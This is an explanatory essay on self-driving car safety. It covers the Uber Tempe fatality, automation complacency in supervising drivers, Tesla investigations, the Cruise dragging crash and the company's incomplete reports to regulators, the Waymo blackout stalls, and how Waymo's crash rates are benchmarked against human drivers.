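Uber's software used an object's earlier positions to predict its path, but discarded them whenever the object's label changed. The woman had been walking across the road for several seconds, yet each new label made the software treat her as a new object with no history. When a label lasted long enough for a history to build up, the prediction was still wrong, because the software predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. Labeling her correctly might not have been enough either, because the software did not treat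 crossing the road as a likely goal for a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, and could predict it only after tracking her consistently as a pedestrian.

Uber knew that people crossed there. Its operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers, and their training included motorised dummies that moved into the road.

### A reason for every choice

Uber suppressed braking because of false alarms. A car that brakes hard for a drifting plastic bag may get hit from behind, and Uber's engineers expected unfinished software to make such mistakes. If avoiding a collision required a deceleration of more than 7 metres per second squared, or very abrupt braking, the software waited one second. During that second, it checked whether the hazard was real, or the operator could take over, though no alert sounded to prompt her. If the car could still avoid the collision after the wait,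 it braked as hard as its settings allowed. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gently, because it was not set to brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

That last rule probably mattered in Tempe. The car was about 22 metres from the woman when the suppression began. By a rough calculation, braking at once within the limits set for the car that night would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 to about 35 mph, because the brakes could not engage quickly enough. Uber later quadrupled the limit on how abruptly they could engage. With that setting, the car would have hit her at about 23 mph, with about a third of the energy it had at 39 mph.

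The Volvo also had factory-installed emergency braking that could detect pedestrians, but Uber's system switched it off whenever the car drove itself. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the brake module had no way to resolve conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming perfect sensors. Its factory system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. A British research centre reproduced the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot. After the crash, Uber resolved the conflict between the systems by moving its radars to another frequency and working out with Volvo which system should take priority.

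Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two employees, one to watch the road and the other to record anything unusual on a laptop. Uber then removed the second employee and gave the driver a tablet that made recording simpler, which allowed it to put more cars on the road. The remaining operator now sometimes had to look away from the road as part of her job.

Each of these decisions is defensible if an alert person is behind the wheel, but together they made that person the only protection. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department, and its head of operations doubled as safety manager, so noticing this was nobody's sole job.

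The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the phone, and looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor oversight as a contributing factor. It estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start braking in time. Leveson's objection about the *Herald of Free Enterprise* could also be raised against this division between cause and contributing factor, since a sleeping crewman on that ship was likewise the last protection in a system that other people had designed.

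Uber had a camera pointed at the operator but rarely looked at the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, occasional checks caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy, and Uber dismissed nine of them. The number of violations should have suggested that the problem went beyond a few careless employees.

### Why people are poor monitors

It is hard to stay attentive while watching a machine that almost never fails. Attention declines with time when nothing happens, often within half an hour, even in people who are trying hard. A driver who is steering gets constant feedback, because the car drifts if she stops paying attention, but a driver who is supervising gets none until she has to act.

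Experience makes this worse. The Tempe operator had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself, and each uneventful trip gave her some reason to expect the next to be uneventful too. Psychologists call the result *automation complacency*, which means monitoring an automated system less carefully than one should, usually because it seldom fails. According to the NTSB, studies have found it in air traffic control, aviation and simulated industrial plants, and people are worse at detecting failures when they are rare. The NTSB had also found driver inattention and overreliance on automation in two earlier crashes of cars with driver assistance, in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018.

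Some experiments have tested whether visible mistakes help people trust a machine the right amount. *"Good Enough" Agents* (Rodriguez, 2023) reports two experiments on recommendation software, with 526 and 529 participants, that varied the quality of the recommendations, whether the software explained them, and how much control people had over it. Explanations and controls, which designers often add to win trust, could lead people to trust the software too much. Worse recommendations counteracted this because people went back to using their own judgement. In another experiment, 119 people made decisions with robots shown in different forms. A less reliable robot could again help them calibrate their trust, because they noticed several of its errors.

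The results fit what happened in Tempe, because people adjust their trust to the errors they see, and a machine that is nearly good enough makes very few. But the experiments did not involve driving, and a carmaker can't make its software worse to keep drivers attentive.

### Why the two failure rates cannot simply be multiplied

Suppose that a car's software mishandles 1 in 1,000 hazards and that a supervising driver misses 1 in 10 of those errors. Together they fail once in 10,000 hazards. If engineers make the software ten times better, the same multiplication gives one failure in 100,000. This holds only if the driver's skill stays fixed, and the correct formula is

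P(both fail) = P(software fails) × P(driver misses it, given that the software has failed)

When the system makes fewer errors, the driver watches less carefully, so the share of errors she misses might rise from 1 in 10 to 1 in 2, or even to 9 in 10.

| Software fails | Driver misses the error | Both fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
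| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9 in 10 | about 1 in 11,000 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 4,000 |

In the fourth row, the software is ten times better than at the start, but the software and driver together are hardly any better. In the last row, the software is twice as good as at the start, but the combination is two and a half times worse because the driver's attention fell faster than the software improved. Modest improvements are therefore the most dangerous. Once the software is good enough, the driver's attention hardly matters, but a car has to pass through this dangerous middle stage to get there.

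The miss rates in the table are invented, but 1 in 10 is probably too low for Tempe, where the operator was looking down about a third of the time. The formula also covers shared causes of failure such as fog and glare, which make the software more likely to fail and make it harder for the driver to see what the software has missed.

A miss rate also depends on how much time the driver has. *Takeover time* is the time a person needs to look up, understand the situation and act. The alert in Tempe sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was less than 4 metres from the woman, so even an excellent driver would have failed. An automatic brake needs no takeover time. In Volvo's simulation, the factory system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked by itself at 1.4 seconds. To stop short of the woman, a person would have had to be braking fully about 2 seconds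 before impact, half a second after the warning. The automatic brake started later but still avoided her in most of the simulated runs, because slowing the car gave her time to get out of its way.

### Watching the driver

Defenders of human backup reply that Uber implemented it badly, and they have a good case. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again, limited the speed to 25 mph and installed a camera system that tracked the driver's gaze in real time. The system alerted drivers who looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. The NTSB said these changes began to address the failures of oversight.

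The operator looked down 6 seconds before impact, and full braking had to begin about 2 seconds before impact to stop the car in time. An alert after 2 seconds of looking away would have left her about 2 seconds to look up, see the woman and brake, which is possible but tight. An alert after 4 seconds would have come too late to stop the car, though it could have reduced the impact speed. A shorter threshold would set off more alerts for harmless glances at a mirror or the tablet, and drivers learn to ignore a system that alerts them too often.

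Monitoring could have helped more by changing what the operator did earlier. About 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road, she looked down for 26.5 seconds straight. A supervisor alerted to this could have called her in before the second lap. This works for employees, who can lose their jobs, but private drivers have no supervisor. A camera also tracks only where someone is looking, so it can miss a driver who is watching the road but thinking about something else.

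### Supervised driving on public roads

Millions of private drivers now do a version of the Tempe operator's job. With a *supervised driving system*, which the industry calls Level 2, the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. Tesla has equipped cars in the US with two such systems, Autopilot and the more capable Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. Its cars monitor the driver with a cabin camera and by sensing hands on the steering wheel.

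These checks do not always keep drivers awake, as SlashGear's *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel* shows. In November 2026, police in Ottawa charged a Tesla driver whom an officer had seen with his eyes closed and hands off the wheel. A US congressman had already asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, to act on misuse of both systems, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). He cited a news report that collected as many as 43 videos of Tesla drivers asleep with FSD on. The videos show that the monitoring can fail, but not how often, because they leave out drivers whom an alert woke.

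A crash in Fairfield, California, on 13 October 2026 may be a more serious example. A Tesla drove through the cones and flares closing off a motorway and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said that he had been asleep with FSD on, but investigators had not confirmed that it was active, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*. Nearly three years earlier, Tesla had recalled about two million cars to strengthen Autopilot's checks that drivers were paying attention.

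NHTSA's largest current investigation of FSD concerns the warnings drivers get. It began in October 2024 with four crashes in poor visibility, including one in which a Tesla killed a pedestrian. In March 2026 the agency, by then looking at nine crashes, upgraded it to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million cars. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* explains that the upgrade means NHTSA has found enough to suggest that the safety problem may be real and significant. FSD relies on cameras and has a function that should detect when glare, fog or dust has degraded their view. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* reports that regulators found evidence that this function can miss the problem or warn the driver too late, and that they know of incidents in which FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.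 If the regulators are right, some of these drivers were in much the same position as the Tempe operator, with an alert that came too late to help.

In October 2025 NHTSA opened a separate investigation into traffic violations by 2.88 million Teslas with FSD, including running red lights and turning into oncoming lanes. It was then reviewing 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injured people, according to Sina's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a repost of a Chinese news agency's report. In June 2026 the agency also began investigating a Tesla that hit a house in Katy, Texas, killing a 76-year-old woman, reportedly while driver assistance was in use. It has opened nearly 50 special investigations of Tesla crashes since 2016, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026).

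None of this establishes whether a supervised Tesla is safer or more dangerous than an ordinary car. UA.News' *Tesla crashes into truck in Florida, killing three* cites a count by the news site Electrek, in which Tesla reported 264 crashes involving driver assistance in September 2026, the highest monthly figure in the available data. But the count doesn't include mileage, so it gives no crash rate. It also groups crashes by the month Tesla reported them, and one of the September reports concerned a crash in May. Companies must also report any crash in which the system was active in the 30 seconds before the crash, whether or not it contributed.

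The public records leave out much of what an outsider would need to judge a crash. Citing confidential business information, Tesla withheld the software version and the description of the May crash, in which a Model 3 hit an overturned truck in Florida. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes the same problem with redacted federal records. The NTSB could explain the Tempe crash because it had the car's data and a video of the operator's eyes. To find out whether driver monitoring works, researchers would need similar records from many ordinary trips, including how often drivers looked away and how quickly they responded to an alert. The same measurements would be useful for staff who assist driverless cars remotely, who may have to understand a situation they were not watching when it began.

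## When a driverless car cannot continue: Cruise in 2023 and the San Francisco blackout of 2025

A driverless taxi has no driver to alert, so its fallback has to bring it to a *minimal risk condition* without help, usually by pulling over or stopping where it is. The term is misleading because the remaining risk need not be the lowest available. As the computer engineer Philip Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the term means only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash.

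Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco whose response to a fault depended on how well they could still drive. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, describes these responses in a review published by Cruise (2024). A car with a minor fault worked until the end of its shift, and one with a more serious fault finished its trip and went back for repair. A car pulled over if the fault threatened its ability to drive. A car that had lost part of its main driving system slowed gradually while avoiding places such as junctions, and one that had lost the whole system stopped quickly in its lane.

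The City and County of San Francisco (2023) complained in comments to federal regulators that in most of the early incidents Cruise's cars had failed in traffic lanes, and that Cruise had to send people to retrieve them. The company therefore had a strong reason to prefer that its cars pull over rather than stop in their lanes.

### The crash of 2 October 2023

At about 9:30 that evening, an empty Cruise car was waiting at a red light next to a Nissan with a human driver. After the light turned green, a woman stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. In the 2.6 seconds she took to cross the Cruise car's lane, the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its software predicted that she would be out of the way when it arrived. The prediction was correct, but oncoming traffic then stopped her in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her at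 21.7 mph without braking and threw her in front of the Cruise car.

The car had been tracking both the woman and the Nissan, and the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision between them. But the software checked only whether either of them would enter the car's path. The woman landed about 6.5 metres ahead of the car, 0.78 seconds before it hit her. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her only by starting to brake at that instant. The car sent the brake command about half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph.

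Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, since people need more than a second to react. Koopman replies that the companies promise faster reactions than a human's, and that the car had earlier warnings. It had detected a person stranded in the next lane, and then a collision there 2.9 seconds before it hit her. His argument about the earlier warnings is stronger than the one about reaction speed, because the last 0.78 seconds left no time to recognise what had landed in the road. If the car had slowed when the woman got stuck, it would have had more time to stop, and would have hit her less hard if it still couldn't.

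The car's front wheel ran over her, and the car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. Its collision detection software then determined whether the car should stay put or pull over, based on what it had hit and where. The software did not keep classifying the woman as a pedestrian, but this made no difference here because it treated anything other than a vehicle or another large object as a vulnerable person. It got the location wrong because she was so close to the front of the car that its body hid her from the lidar, except for one raised leg that pointed towards the next lane. The software recorded a side impact, which it ranked as less severe than a frontal one, and made the car pull over.

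Even that order might have done no harm, because the car was already in the outermost lane. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software calculated that the car still had to move. After standing still for about a twentieth of a second, the car dragged the woman about 6 metres, at up to 7.7 mph.

The car stopped because her body was holding back one side of it. This made its wheels turn by different amounts, which the software interpreted as a malfunction. Otherwise, according to Koopman, the car might have dragged her up to 30 metres. Her legs were visible to one of its side cameras the whole time. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash, so a programme that counted only broken parts would not have recorded it.

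### Why pulling over was wrong here

After most collisions, pulling over is sensible, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause a second crash or hold up an ambulance. But pulling over is dangerous in the rare case when the collision has left someone under the car.

Suppose that dragging a trapped person does, on average, 1,000 times as much harm as leaving the car in its lane for a minute. Pulling over is then better only if the chance that someone is trapped is below about 1 in 1,000. The average chance across all collisions, including minor ones, may well be that low. It is much higher when a car has just hit something low in front of it and, a moment earlier, lost track of a person nearby. Cruise's software had both pieces of information, but it applied the response for a side impact.

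The car also did not have to decide immediately. Cruise's remote assistance staff, contractors in Arizona, connected to it within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. One of them later recalled seeing the woman flung onto the bonnet and hearing the bumps. Koopman recommends that after any collision a car wait briefly for remote assistance before it moves. Waiting 30 seconds would have delayed the traffic behind, but it would have given the staff time to tell the car to stay where it was. They could still make mistakes, because they watch delayed video and may have no view under the car. A bystander called the emergency services, and Koopman found no sign that anyone working for Cruise did.

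### What the recall changed

Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems in November 2023. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the fault could recur after a collision with a pedestrian lying low in the car's path, and with the new software the car would have stayed still on 2 October. The update covered only the collision detection system, so it did not stop cars from accelerating towards an occupied crosswalk or make the software account for a likely collision in the next lane.

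Cruise estimated that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million. By the exponential formula, the chance of at least one such collision in five million miles was between 5% and 39%, so Cruise could easily have missed the problem however carefully it watched its cars. A fleet that drove a million miles a day would have one every 10 to 100 days on average. Road testing is therefore a poor way to find such a fault, and engineers have to look for it by asking what could be under the car before it moves.

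### The incomplete account

Cruise met its regulators the day after the crash. By then, more than 100 of its employees knew about the dragging, according to an inquiry that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and published with Exponent's review. Those who briefed the regulators decided to play a video without explaining it. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept the officials from seeing all of it clearly, and nobody from Cruise told them what they had missed. Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with news reports that blamed their car for the collision and left out the Nissan.

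The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, gives a harsher account in its *Order of Suspension* (2023). The DMV says that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permit on the grounds that the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information.

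Cruise also left the dragging out of its written report to the federal regulator, NHTSA, and did not correct the omission in a second report ten days after the crash. Quinn Emanuel, which worked for Cruise and interviewed none of the regulators, found no proof that anyone meant to mislead them. But Cruise later accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000 in a settlement announced in the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

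This makes reliability harder to measure, because most of the data on failures comes from the companies. Quinn Emanuel's report calls the crash the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles of Cruise driving. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the federal investigation after Cruise had gone out of business, counts five collisions between Cruise cars and pedestrians, three of them with injuries. The two counts may cover different cars or periods, but someone who read only the first would think much better of Cruise's record.

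### The blackout of 20 December 2025

Two years later, many driverless taxis in the same city stopped moving during a power cut. They belonged to Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. A substation fire helped cause the power cut, which affected about a third of San Francisco and lasted more than 24 hours in some homes, according to SFist's *Waymo Safety Concerns During Emergencies Being Discussed In SF Hearing* (2026). At one point 130,000 customers had no power, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

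The traffic signals went dark too. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car sometimes asks a person to confirm that it may go. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, that requests for confirmation spiked and created a backlog, and that some cars added to the congestion while they waited for an answer. Waymo then suspended the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that normal service had resumed by Sunday evening.

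More details came out at a City Hall hearing in March 2026. The city knew of 63 cases in which a car had stopped in a junction to wait for instructions, and Waymo disclosed that about 70 people were on duty at any given time to help its cars worldwide, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions*. KTVU's *Waymo response during storms topic of San Francisco hearing* reports that emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once waited on hold for 53 minutes. A city supervisor said stalled cars had got in the way of emergency vehicles heading for the burning substation.

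If 63 were the full count, Waymo's cars would have handled about 99.1% of dark junctions without stopping in one, and blocked about one for every 110 they crossed, on a day when fire engines needed the roads. The true failure rate could be higher. At a state hearing in January, Waymo's lawyer declined to say how many cars had stalled while waiting for confirmation, and called the number a trade secret.

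The accounts also differ on the cause. CBS News reports that the mobile network failed and cut the cars off from their base, whereas Waymo's statement mentions only the backlog. The cause matters because hiring more staff would shorten a backlog but would not help a car that cannot reach them.

### One cause, a thousand requests

A company that plans its remote assistance around ordinary days relies on cars getting into difficulty independently. One meets a fallen branch, another a badly parked van, and their requests are spread over the day. Take a fleet of 1,000 cars that each ask for help once an hour, with each answer taking 30 seconds. The average number of staff busy at any moment is

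1,000 × 1 × 30 / 3,600 ≈ 8.3

Requests arrive at random, so some spare capacity is necessary, but not much. If the requests really are independent, the chance that 30 or more cars need help at once is about 1 in 200 million.

That calculation does not hold in a power cut, a common-cause failure that puts hundreds of cars in the same difficulty within minutes, even though every car is in working order. If each car now needs help twenty times an hour, about 167 staff are busy at once. With fewer staff, some cars must wait for help, and a waiting car stands still, possibly in a junction. The table shows the results for several staffing levels, assuming that answers vary in length around an average of 30 seconds on an ordinary day and that each car drives for two and a half minutes between requests in a blackout.

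| Staff on duty | Average wait on an ordinary day | Cars moving at any moment in the blackout |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 34 seconds | 45 of 1,000 |
| 10 | 9 seconds | 50 of 1,000 |
| 12 | 1.4 seconds | 60 of 1,000 |
| 70 | almost none | 350 of 1,000 |
| 167 | almost none | up to 833 of 1,000 |

With 12 people on duty, this company would look well prepared on a normal day. In the blackout, 940 of its cars would be stopped at any moment, each for about 39 minutes per request. Waymo's real figures were different, and its statement gives neither the number of requests nor the time each one took.

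Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that every car can drive off as soon as it gets an answer. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) notes that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others. Staff may then have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system presents each request as a separate problem. Help was also scarce when the cars most needed it, because the power cut had filled the streets with other traffic and kept the emergency services busy.

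### Four remedies and their costs

Hiring more staff is simple but wasteful. To be ready for the blackout in the example, the company would need 155 people on duty in addition to the 12 who are enough on a normal day. Keeping the extra staff on duty around the clock would take about 1.4 million paid hours a year, nearly all of them idle. On-call staff would be cheaper, but the junctions would fill up before they logged in.

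Waymo chose to give its cars more autonomy. It said it would send them information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively", and later reported that it had updated the software. In the example, cutting the requests from twenty an hour to two would reduce the number of busy staff from 167 to 17. But the change also removes a check that Waymo had introduced out of caution. If the staff had been correcting one dangerous decision in every 10,000, a fleet that makes 20,000 such decisions an hour would now carry out two dangerous ones every hour. The 7,000 crossings do not show the size of this risk, because a person had approved some of them.

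Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that less human involvement would make the cars safer. He said they could have pulled over without a mobile connection, but that the rules required one. A car could follow a simple version of his advice by leaving the junction and parking if no human answered within a minute. The Cruise crash does not count against this, because a car that has only stopped at a dark signal has not hit anyone. The car would still need a free space at the kerb and a clear path to it.

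Regulators can also limit the number of cars. If all 70 of Waymo's staff did nothing but answer requests, they could handle 8,400 cars that each sent one request an hour, but only 420 that each sent twenty. A limit strict enough for a blackout would therefore remove 95% of the cars on every ordinary day. That would be a loss to passengers, and also to safety if the cars injure fewer people than human drivers do, as Waymo claims. A temporary limit would do less harm. Waymo could have parked its fleet as soon as the first signals failed, but that would have stranded some passengers and cancelled other rides over what might have been a brief local fault. Regulators can also restrict where the cars drive, as California did when it ordered Waymo off the state's freeways in November 2026 after trouble in construction zones, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways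 due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026).

Giving local authorities the power to move the cars is the only one of these remedies that works whatever has stopped them, even without a network. Emergency workers can already switch off a Waymo's driving system and move the car by hand. But police had to help clear cars from at least four junctions during the blackout, according to Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos*. The city's emergency director complained that her responders were becoming the company's roadside assistance. Waymo answered that responders had asked for this ability and that it did not want its use to become the default. A fee for each car the city has to move would shift the cost to the company, but police would still lose time during an emergency. An override also has to keep out thieves and pranksters without slowing down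 a firefighter who has never used it.

More autonomy is probably the best defence against another blackout, but it helps only in situations engineers have foreseen. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes Koopman's argument that, after a failure like this one, regulators should demand proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake, which could knock out the traffic signals, overload the network and block the kerbs at the same time. One practical test would be to cut off remote assistance to a fleet in a simulator, or to a few dozen cars on closed roads, and count how many clear the junctions unaided.

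Stalled Waymos contributed to gridlock during San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations in 2026, and the mayor asked the state for rules on driverless cars at major events and in emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic*, 2026). Later that month, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) reported on proposed federal standards to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews.

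## Waymo's crash record and how a low failure rate is measured

Waymo's claim that its cars injure fewer people than human drivers do is hard to check. Serious crashes are rare even among human drivers, so a self-driving car can go a very long way without one and still be no safer than they are.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose that a fleet has driven n miles without killing anyone. Its death rate may be close to zero, or it may be higher and the fleet has been lucky. By the exponential formula, a fleet with a rate of λ deaths per mile has a chance of exp(−λn) of covering n miles without one. Statisticians commonly reject any rate that would make such a clean record less than 5% likely. The highest rate they cannot reject is therefore the one for which

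exp(−λn) = 0.05, so that λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

After 100 million miles without a death, the 95% upper bound on the death rate is 3 per 100 million miles. A bound calculated this way is too low at most 5% of the time. The same reasoning applies to tasks, so a robot arm that succeeds in all 20 tests may still fail about one time in seven.

In *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads. Setting 3/n equal to that rate gives n ≈ 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need 12.5 years to drive that far. Google's test fleet, which later became Waymo, had 55 cars at the time and had covered about 1.3 million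 miles. Reported injuries were about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars matched the human injury rate.

Those 275 million miles would show only that the cars were probably no worse than human drivers. If the cars were 20% safer, they would have to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of proving that they were safer.

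*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), an engineering paper, criticizes such estimates for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The error is small in the 11-billion-mile case, because about 100 people would die over that distance. But for cars 90% safer than human drivers, the same formula gives only about 70 million miles, which is too low because even a perfect record takes 275 million. An exact calculation gives about 435 million. Cars that are much safer than human drivers can therefore show it in a small fraction of the distance that slightly safer cars need.

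### One death, or one update

If there has been one death, the upper bound becomes about 4.7/n, the rate at which the chance of one death or none is 5%. The table gives the upper bounds for more deaths.

| Deaths so far | 95% upper bound on the rate | Miles needed to match 1.09 deaths per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 578 million |
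| 3 | 7.8/n | 711 million |
| 10 | 17.0/n | 1.56 billion |

If a fleet had its first death just short of 275 million miles, it would need to drive about 160 million more without another death to support the same claim about its safety. The cars would be no more dangerous than before, but their record would be weaker evidence that they are safe.

Software updates raise a different problem, because the old miles were driven by a program that is no longer in use. In June 2026, Waymo (2026) reported driving more than 4 million miles a week. If it replaced its software every month and restarted the count each time, each version would have about 17 million miles. Even with no deaths, the upper bound on each version's death rate would be about 17 per 100 million miles, or 16 times the human rate. Restarting the count is too strict, since most updates leave most of the driving unchanged. But counting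 all the old miles requires assuming that no update made the cars more dangerous.

### The figures through June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, about 90% of them in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of who was at fault, with a benchmark for human drivers in the same places.

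| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in the vehicle itself | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% fewer |

Waymo's percentages imply that its cars were in about 3 serious crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. A count this small could easily have been higher or lower by chance. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, so even at the upper end, Waymo would have had about 85% fewer than the benchmark.

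The count could also be incomplete. Waymo classifies a crash as serious only if a police report says it was, and marks it as unknown if it hasn't obtained the report in time. Two more serious crashes would reduce the difference from 95% to 91%.

### Building the human benchmark

Waymo starts with police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles. It also leaves out freeways because its cars have driven too few miles on them for a comparison. The published rates therefore don't cover the freeway construction zones that led California to restrict Waymo in November 2026.

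The next step is to count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A driverless car that hits someone else's car after 100 miles has the same record as each of those drivers, but it would look twice as bad if compared with the rate of one crash in 200 miles. In 2022, police nationwide recorded 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

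According to Driverless Future, a website about the industry, Kalra and Paddock should have counted fatal crashes rather than people killed, because one crash can kill several people. With the website's figures, this change would raise their 275 million miles to about 300 million.

Waymo then weights the benchmark by location. Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. If a robotaxi company does 70% of its driving downtown, its rate should be compared with 4.8, the rate human drivers would have if they also did 70% of their driving there. Waymo does this calculation on a grid of small map cells. It lacks suitable data to adjust for time of day in the same way, although crash rates are generally higher late at night.

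The benchmark for injury crashes also includes a correction for crashes not reported to the police. A federal study estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo divides the police figure by 0.68. Without the correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's cars would have 74% fewer injury crashes instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the benchmarks for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags, so those human rates are probably too low and make Waymo's advantage look smaller than it is.

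Waymo calculates confidence intervals, which show how far chance alone could have moved the results but do not account for errors in the benchmark. For example, the national figure of 32% may be wrong for San Francisco, and more driving would not correct it.

### Independent counts

Waymo employees developed most of these methods, and the company has an interest in the result. Waymo says that the papers were peer reviewed and that anyone can download the data and repeat the analysis. Its crash counts come from reports required by federal law, which the company writes itself.

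The best independent check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers. The researchers avoided the correction for unreported crashes by reading the federal reports and judging whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Of 736 crashes involving driverless or supervised cars from all companies, they excluded 78% as too minor. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of the remaining crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% below the human rate of 4.06 (confidence interval 60% to 75%). Injury crashes were 81% less frequent, close to Waymo's own figure.

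The method depends on what companies choose to write in their crash reports. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had a language model apply a similar test to federal reports. The model labelled 47% of the crashes whose reports named a police agency as too minor to report, nearly always because the company's written account did not mention the police. Teoh and colleagues found police involvement in 16% of the crashes they had judged too minor. If the same share of Waymo's 308 minor driverless crashes belonged in the count, its crash rate would rise to about 2.3 per million miles, still 44% below the human rate.

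In San Francisco, the two analyses use very different benchmarks. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there than its human benchmark of 6.71 per million miles, which is about 4.56 before correcting for unreported crashes. Teoh and colleagues found a human rate of only 1.27. In Phoenix, the two uncorrected rates are almost identical, at about 1.33. Part of the San Francisco gap is probably legitimate, because their IIHS average covers a wider urban area and Waymo weights its benchmark towards the busier streets where its cars drive. If the IIHS rate were the benchmark, with Waymo's correction for underreporting, Waymo would have about 64% fewer injury crashes there instead of 90%. That reduction is still large, but its size depends heavily on which streets count as comparable.

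Counting all crashes, the IIHS found that Waymo's cars had 76% fewer than human drivers in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles and 35% fewer in San Francisco. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the smaller reduction in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was slightly higher than human drivers', but its cars had driven few miles there.

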